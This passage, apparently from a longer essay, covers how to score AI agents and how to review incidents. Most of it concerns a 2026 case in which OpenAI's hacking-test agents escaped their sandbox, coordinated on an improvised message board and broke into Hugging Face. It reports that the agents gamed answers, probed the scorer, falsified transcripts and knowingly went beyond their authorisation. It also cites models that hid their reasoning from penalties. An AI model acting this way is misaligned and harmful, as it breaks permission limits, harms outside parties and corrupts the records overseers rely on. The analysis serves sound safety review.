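In the shop, Mistral beat Kimi on results but fell behind once following the rules also counted. The models also tended to make different errors. Mistral often made up flight details or miscalculated refunds, Kimi mostly misstated the policy, and GPT-5 sometimes promised an action and then didn't take it.

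Language models that judge other models can be biased, and here GPT-5 judged its own runs along with the others. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline setting themselves and agreed with the judge on about 94 to 95 per cent of them for each model. This shows that false accusations are uncommon, but not how many violations the judge missed. They also found that the simulated customer occasionally approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry it out and sometimes passed by luck.

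This is a fair ex ante test because the agent has the rules from the start. But many of the failures are not really lucky decisions, because a fuller check of the outcome would also have caught them. For example, a customer who hears a false refund figure has been misled whatever the database contains. The clearest lucky successes are cases where the agent skips a check, such as whether a ticket qualifies for a refund, and the ticket happens to qualify.

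The gate is also crude, because it disqualifies a run for leaving a question unanswered just as it does for making a forbidden refund. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by their risk. They also note that the two policy questions need explicit rules, so the method can miss unwritten standards that an experienced clerk would follow.

### Which score suits which task

The choice of method depends mostly on what the tester knows and whether mistakes can be undone.

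| Task | Suitable score | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Poker, or trading in a simulated market | The result with luck subtracted | The odds of each chance event, and value estimates fixed in advance |
| Choosing between tools with known records | The share of choices with the highest expected value | A calculated best choice, and cases in which it changes |
| Sorting claims when experts disagree | The consistency of the choices | Many comparable decisions |
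| Customer service | Success without a serious breach of the rules | Written rules, ranked by seriousness |
| Repairing code in a disposable copy | The pass rate over repeated runs, and the cost | Thorough tests that the agent cannot see |
| Deleting files or making payments | Whether the agent checked before each irreversible step | A list of those steps and a log of what the agent read |

For coding, a path score is most useful for picking out runs that a person should read. It depends too much on the choice of reference runs to settle which of two similar models is better. For deletions and payments, the tester can write the rule directly, such as requiring the agent to read the log before it deletes a folder. The careless agent then fails on the first folder, even if all 20 are unused.

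Testers can combine several checks, but some sound runs will probably fail. Sediqin and colleagues trusted a pass only if regrading confirmed it, the agent had visibly worked out the answer, it had made no seriously false claim of success, and repeated runs gave the same result. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes, or 22.6 per cent, met all four conditions. If each check wrongly rejected 10 per cent of sound passes, independently of the others, about a third of sound passes would fail at least one. Some of the 65 rejected passes may therefore have been sound, and a tester would have to read them to find out which.

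## Reviewing an incident that involves an AI agent

An *incident review* is an inquiry after a harmful or unexpected event into what happened, why, and what should change. Unlike a tester, who can run a task hundreds of times, reviewers usually have a single event to study, and they already know that it ended badly. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents for hacking skills when the agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" it could have responded sooner. To test that statement, a reviewer has to separate what OpenAI's staff knew at the time from what is known now.

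### Repair, compensation and blame

A review can serve three purposes, and the result matters differently to each.

| Purpose | Main question | Should the result count? |
|---|---|---|
| **Repair** | What would stop this from happening again? | Yes, as a guide to where the weaknesses are |
| **Compensation** | Who should pay for the damage? | Yes, because the payment depends on the damage |
| **Blame** | Did anyone decide badly? | Only as a clue to what they knew and did |

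Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, kept these purposes apart. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes him as seeing "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, though its staff could still have been careless. A few days later, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, and for details of the attack that others could study. He wanted something close to compensation, and information for repair, without accusing anyone of malice.

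Reviewers can use hindsight to decide what to repair, because a weakness needs fixing even if nobody could have known about it. But hindsight can also lead to bad repairs. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that people at work mostly do what makes sense to them, given their goals, knowledge and focus. Suppose an engineer silences an alarm just before a server fails. A reviewer who knows about the failure may write that she ignored a clear warning and recommend retraining her. But if the alarm had sounded 200 times that month without a fault, the next engineer would probably silence it too, so the company needs a better alarm.

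Reviewers can also focus too much on exactly how the last accident happened, much as some models in Nakayashiki's experiment abandoned the better tool after one chance failure. The accident is a good guide to where to look, but the company should decide how much to spend on a repair based on how often the problem is likely to recur.

Safety specialists often recommend a *just culture*, in which people can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment but still answer for reckless conduct. The psychologist James Reason suggested a substitution test, in which the reviewer asks whether someone else with the same training would have done the same in that situation. If so, blaming this person achieves little. A whole team that has got used to skipping a check can pass this test, so the reviewer also has to ask who allowed the habit to form. Dekker adds that somebody has to decide whether a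 mistake was honest or negligent, and that it matters who decides; when a company reviews its own incident, the company makes that decision about itself.

### A review step by step

Suppose an agent clearing old folders from a company's servers deletes one that the payroll program still needs, and nobody gets paid that Friday. A review could go as follows:

1. **Fix the moment of decision.** This is when the agent gave the command to delete, not when the payroll failed. The agent's earlier failure to read the log is a separate decision.
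2. **Rebuild what the agent had in view.** The reviewer collects the instructions, messages and tool results in the agent's context window at that moment.
3. **List what it could have looked up.** For each source, such as the log or the engineer, the reviewer notes whether it was working and how much time it would have taken.
4. **Have people judge the decision before they learn the result.** They see the record only up to the command.
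5. **Rerun the agent from the saved state.** The reviewer counts how often it makes the same choice.
6. **Estimate the range of results.** The reviewer works out what else could have followed from that choice, and how likely each result was.
7. **Repeat the review for each person involved.** Someone gave the agent permission to delete files, and someone else may have turned off the backups.

The second and third steps are based on work by Ezell and colleagues. The others are inferences from the law on hindsight, experiments on outcome bias and methods for testing agents.

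Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups. *System factors* are developers' choices in building the agent, such as its training and standing instructions. *Contextual factors* include the task, the tools and the information in that run. *Cognitive errors* are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. In the payroll case, the standing instructions may have emphasized freeing up space, the log may have been unavailable, or the agent may have misread a date in it. All three could be true at once, and each needs a different fix.

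To tell them apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about its tools. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack the most useful of these records, such as the *chain of thought* (the text in which a model reasons before it acts), because companies contribute voluntarily and the records are sensitive.

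### Records that the agent may have altered

A chain of thought can be misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating, and the models learned to hide the behaviour.

Agents can also tamper with the record of their actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how researchers from two outside organisations examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified some passages, though only on a small scale. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, a reviewer should compare the agent's transcript with logs the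 agent cannot write to, such as the server's list of deleted folders.

The volume of records is another problem. METR's researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A reviewer who does the same could read a random sample of the records in full and count how often the agents' summaries were wrong.

### Judging without the result, and running the agent again

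The result of an incident is hard to hide, because reviewers who receive a single file will guess that something went wrong. The company could mix the payroll file with files on nine similar deletions that did no harm, and end all ten just before the delete command. If the reviewers fault the agent in most of the ten, it has a careless habit. If they fault it only in the payroll file, that file probably contained a warning. The person who prepares the files knows the result and may unconsciously include details that make it look predictable, so the company should decide in advance which records to include.

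Reruns show whether the choice was typical. If the agent deletes the folder without reading the log in 96 of 100 reruns, the developer should look for the cause in its training or instructions. If it does so in 2 of 100, the original choice was an uncommon slip, but at that rate an agent that handles 1,000 folders a day would still make 20 such slips. Even if the agent never repeats the choice in 100 reruns, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent, since an agent with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of making no slips in 100 reruns.

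The reruns need the same model version, the same settings, and tools that return the same results as they did during the incident. They also need to run in a copy of the system where nothing real can be deleted. The reviewer can then change one condition at a time. If making the log available reduces the deletions from 96 to 3, the log's absence was a main cause.

After the July incident, OpenAI similarly built a test of how often its models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. But these results may not carry over to a run in which hundreds of agents encourage one another.

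Considering the range of possible results helps the judges keep the damage in proportion. By the earlier figures, 10 in every 1,000 old folders are still in use. If deleting any of nine of those would take an hour to repair and deleting the tenth would stop the payroll, the agent took a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping the payroll when it deleted an old folder. The judges should weigh that risk instead of the missed wages.

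### Whom to compare the agent with

To call a decision bad, a reviewer needs an idea of what a good decision-maker would have done. In automated driving, regulators have defined this numerically. United Nations Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping, requires cars to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It uses a model of a competent and careful human driver to define which collisions are preventable. When another car starts to cut in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, 0.75 seconds more to start braking and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

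Suppose the automated car is travelling 10 metres per second faster than the car that cuts in. The model driver gets 11.5 metres closer before braking, about 5.5 metres closer while the brakes take hold, and about 4 metres closer at full braking, so he needs a gap of 21 metres to avoid a collision. By this standard, a collision was preventable if the other car cut in 25 metres ahead, but not if it cut in 15 metres ahead. The verdict depends on the gap when the danger became visible, whether or not anyone was hurt.

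The robotaxi company Waymo compares its cars with a stricter model, a driver who is never impaired and always watches a hazard as it develops. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and Waymo said the model driver would have hit the child at about 14. This comparison is a good defence of the braking, but it begins when the child appears, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly past a school. The reviewer therefore has to examine the choice of speed separately.

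An AI agent's reviewer can choose between three comparators:

- **A competent human.** This works well where a profession has settled habits, such as checking before deleting. The reviewer should imagine the human with the agent's information and tools. A clerk who would need an hour to read the log has a better excuse than an agent that needs a second, but the clerk might recognise the payroll folder from years in the office.
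- **A comparable AI system.** The reviewer starts another model from the same saved state. If it reads the log in 95 of 100 runs and the original agent does so in 4, the company could have used a safer agent. The weakness of this comparison is that different models may share a fault. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.
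- **The agent's own instructions.** An agent that ignores an order to read the log has failed by the simplest standard. But instructions may be silent on the point or wrong, and in that case their author may be the one who decided badly.

The agent's instructions are the best place to start because they show what it had permission to do. Where they leave room for judgment, the better standard is usually what a competent human would have done. Comparing the agent with other AI systems is most useful for deciding how to fix the problem, since it shows whether changing the model would help.

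### What OpenAI's agents decided

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had intended them to work alone and without internet access. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. This resembles a large set of reruns and suggests that joining the attack was not one agent's rare slip. But the agents read each other's messages, so their decisions were not independent.

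The agents' view of the task helps to explain what they did. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. METR's researchers found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But the agents believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

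The right fix depends on the agents' motive. In its technical report, OpenAI mostly describes the agents as looking for solutions online. If that was their only motive, hiding the solutions better might have removed it. If METR is right, the agents would still have tried to learn about the scorer, and removing impossible tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck would help more.

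Understanding why the agents acted does not make their decision a good one. One of them reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." A human hired to test one program's security would normally have a written list of the systems she could attack, and breaking into another company would seriously breach it. By that standard, the agents had decided badly before they reached Hugging Face. Outsiders have a harder time comparing the agents' conduct with their instructions because, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave them.

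The damage is a poor measure of how dangerous the behaviour was. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the immediate consequences as limited, but adds that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The agents had also been through training that, OpenAI found, had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their restrictions. One model, for instance, was rewarded for copying a hidden program that it should have recreated. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this is a system factor, and the people who chose the rewards were responsible for it.

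### The alert on 27 June

OpenAI's staff made several decisions in the weeks around the break-in, and each needs its own review. The dates are from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the leaders of incident response did not learn what it meant |
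| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the internal network | Traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert, after an outage, and signs that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline and made repairs |
| 7 July | The repaired service | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Investigated and began stopping the tests |

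The best defence of the advice on 27 June is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so an alert about hacking may not have looked strange. No other company was known to have been harmed, and stopping a large test for every odd alert would waste a lot of work. A reviewer would want to know how many similar alerts the on-call staff had handled that month and how many had turned out to matter.

But the responders had more than an alert to go on, because they had established that agents meant to be isolated were using a message board and moving through the network. Suppose pausing the test for a day loses 1 unit of work, a break-in at another company does 200 units of harm, and a pause to investigate would prevent half of such break-ins. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 1 per cent. Someone who knew only about the probing might honestly have put the chance lower, but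 could hardly have done so if they also knew that agents had reached the internet in May, because the main barrier between the agents and other companies had already failed once.

It is unclear which of these positions the on-call staff were in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, and a reviewer needs that reasoning to settle the question. The advice looks doubtful on the published facts, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how bad it was.

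A blind review could still help. OpenAI could change the names in the alert file, mix it with files from alerts that led to no incident, and give them all to experienced responders elsewhere. Many responders would recognise such a famous case, so OpenAI could also try language models whose training ended before July 2026, though it would need to check their judgment against people's.

### The restart on 7 July

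Staff responded quickly to the second alert. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service, and they took the service offline the same day. They told the software's maker about the weakness on 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet.

The restart is harder to defend than the advice in June. The agents had already got past their restrictions in more than one way, so the staff needed to ask whether the agents would find another. OpenAI can fairly reply that nobody had known about the weakness used in the second escape, but the staff did not have to predict it to ask that question. The repairs closed the routes that the responders knew about and cleared the message board only as a side effect.

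According to OpenAI's timeline, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, after the repairs. If the staff saw these failures, they may have found them reassuring. But three failures are weak evidence, because an agent with a 63 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would still fail all three about 5 per cent of the time.

The staff could also have made the tests safer without giving them up, by running fewer agents, having someone watch them, or cutting them off from outside networks altogether. OpenAI at first denied these test environments all outside access in its response to the July break-in, so the last option was technically possible, although it would have prevented some research. The staff would have to show that restarting on 7 July without these limits was worth the extra risk. Reviewers should not count the speed of the second escape against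 them.

### The detection on 19 July

According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company went a week without knowing that its own agents were responsible.

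The staff on duty had no alert to respond to. The relevant decision was made earlier, when OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July with monitoring that missed the renewed internet access. It is harder to judge whether the staff should have linked Hugging Face's announcement to their agents. Companies are often attacked, and OpenAI describes this as the first known attack by a group of AI agents acting without authorisation, so the link looks much more obvious now than it would have then. But less than two weeks earlier, the staff had found agents attacking one of OpenAI's own services. Searching the company's network logs for traffic to Hugging Face would have been a sensible precaution and would probably have taken little effort.

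The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 that day, agents were reading 956 stored secrets such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts requires teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, they would have had to pause by about 12:33. This is a good argument for the rule, but it doesn't show that the responders did anything wrong, because they had no such rule and at first did not know that the alert came from ExploitGym. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI finally learned the truth when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled after the attack.

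### Did it take hindsight?

The central sentence in OpenAI's report is that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes it with "should have" instead of "could have". As with "honestly" and "reasonably" in the Rendulic judgment, one word changes the meaning, because OpenAI admitted only that there was an opportunity and the misquotation has it admitting a fault. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, also goes further than OpenAI's sentence, since an earlier response might only have delayed the break-in.

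A reviewer can test OpenAI's phrase by crossing out everything that anyone learned after 7 July. The sighting in May, the findings of 27 June and the signs of an internal attack on 5 July all remain. People could know only in hindsight that the agents would attack Hugging Face, or that the message board would help hundreds of them to do it together. But OpenAI's staff had already seen the agents get past their restrictions three times, so they didn't need hindsight to recognize that problem.

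Axios concludes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. This is too harsh about 5 July, when staff acted the same day, but fairer about the other two occasions. OpenAI replies that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* adds that OpenAI initially saw the incident mainly as a security problem and only later as a problem with the models' behaviour.

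This reply may excuse those leaders, just as the commanders in the Minab strike may be excused if they never saw the analyst's note. It does not excuse the company, because its own responders had identified the message board eight days before the second alert. Reviewers should examine how OpenAI arranged for such findings to reach the people who could stop a test. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours staff must report upwards and who can order a pause, which suggests that it also considers those arrangements inadequate.

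There may also have been earlier warnings. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times investigation which found that two employees had emailed executives months before the incident about poor monitoring of models during tests. The employees said the executives added no new safeguards and replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible. Marcus thinks the management should be replaced. The emails are strong evidence that the risk could be foreseen, since two people foresaw it. Before blaming the executives, though, a reviewer should read the emails in full and also look at warnings about problems that never happened. If executives received fifty equally serious warnings that year, they could not have stopped work for each one, but they might have paid for better monitoring, which would have helped with many of them.

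OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says it used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. That is a proper use of hindsight, but a monitor adjusted to one incident will naturally do well on that incident. A fairer test would use records from other incidents and also count false alarms.

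Outsiders know much more about the agents' decisions than about the staff's. METR's researchers focused on 7 to 13 July, and their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. What the staff knew could also matter in court, since the main US hacking law requires intent. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. The most useful documents would be messages from 27 June and 7 July in which staff explained, before anything had happened to Hugging Face, why they thought the tests could continue.
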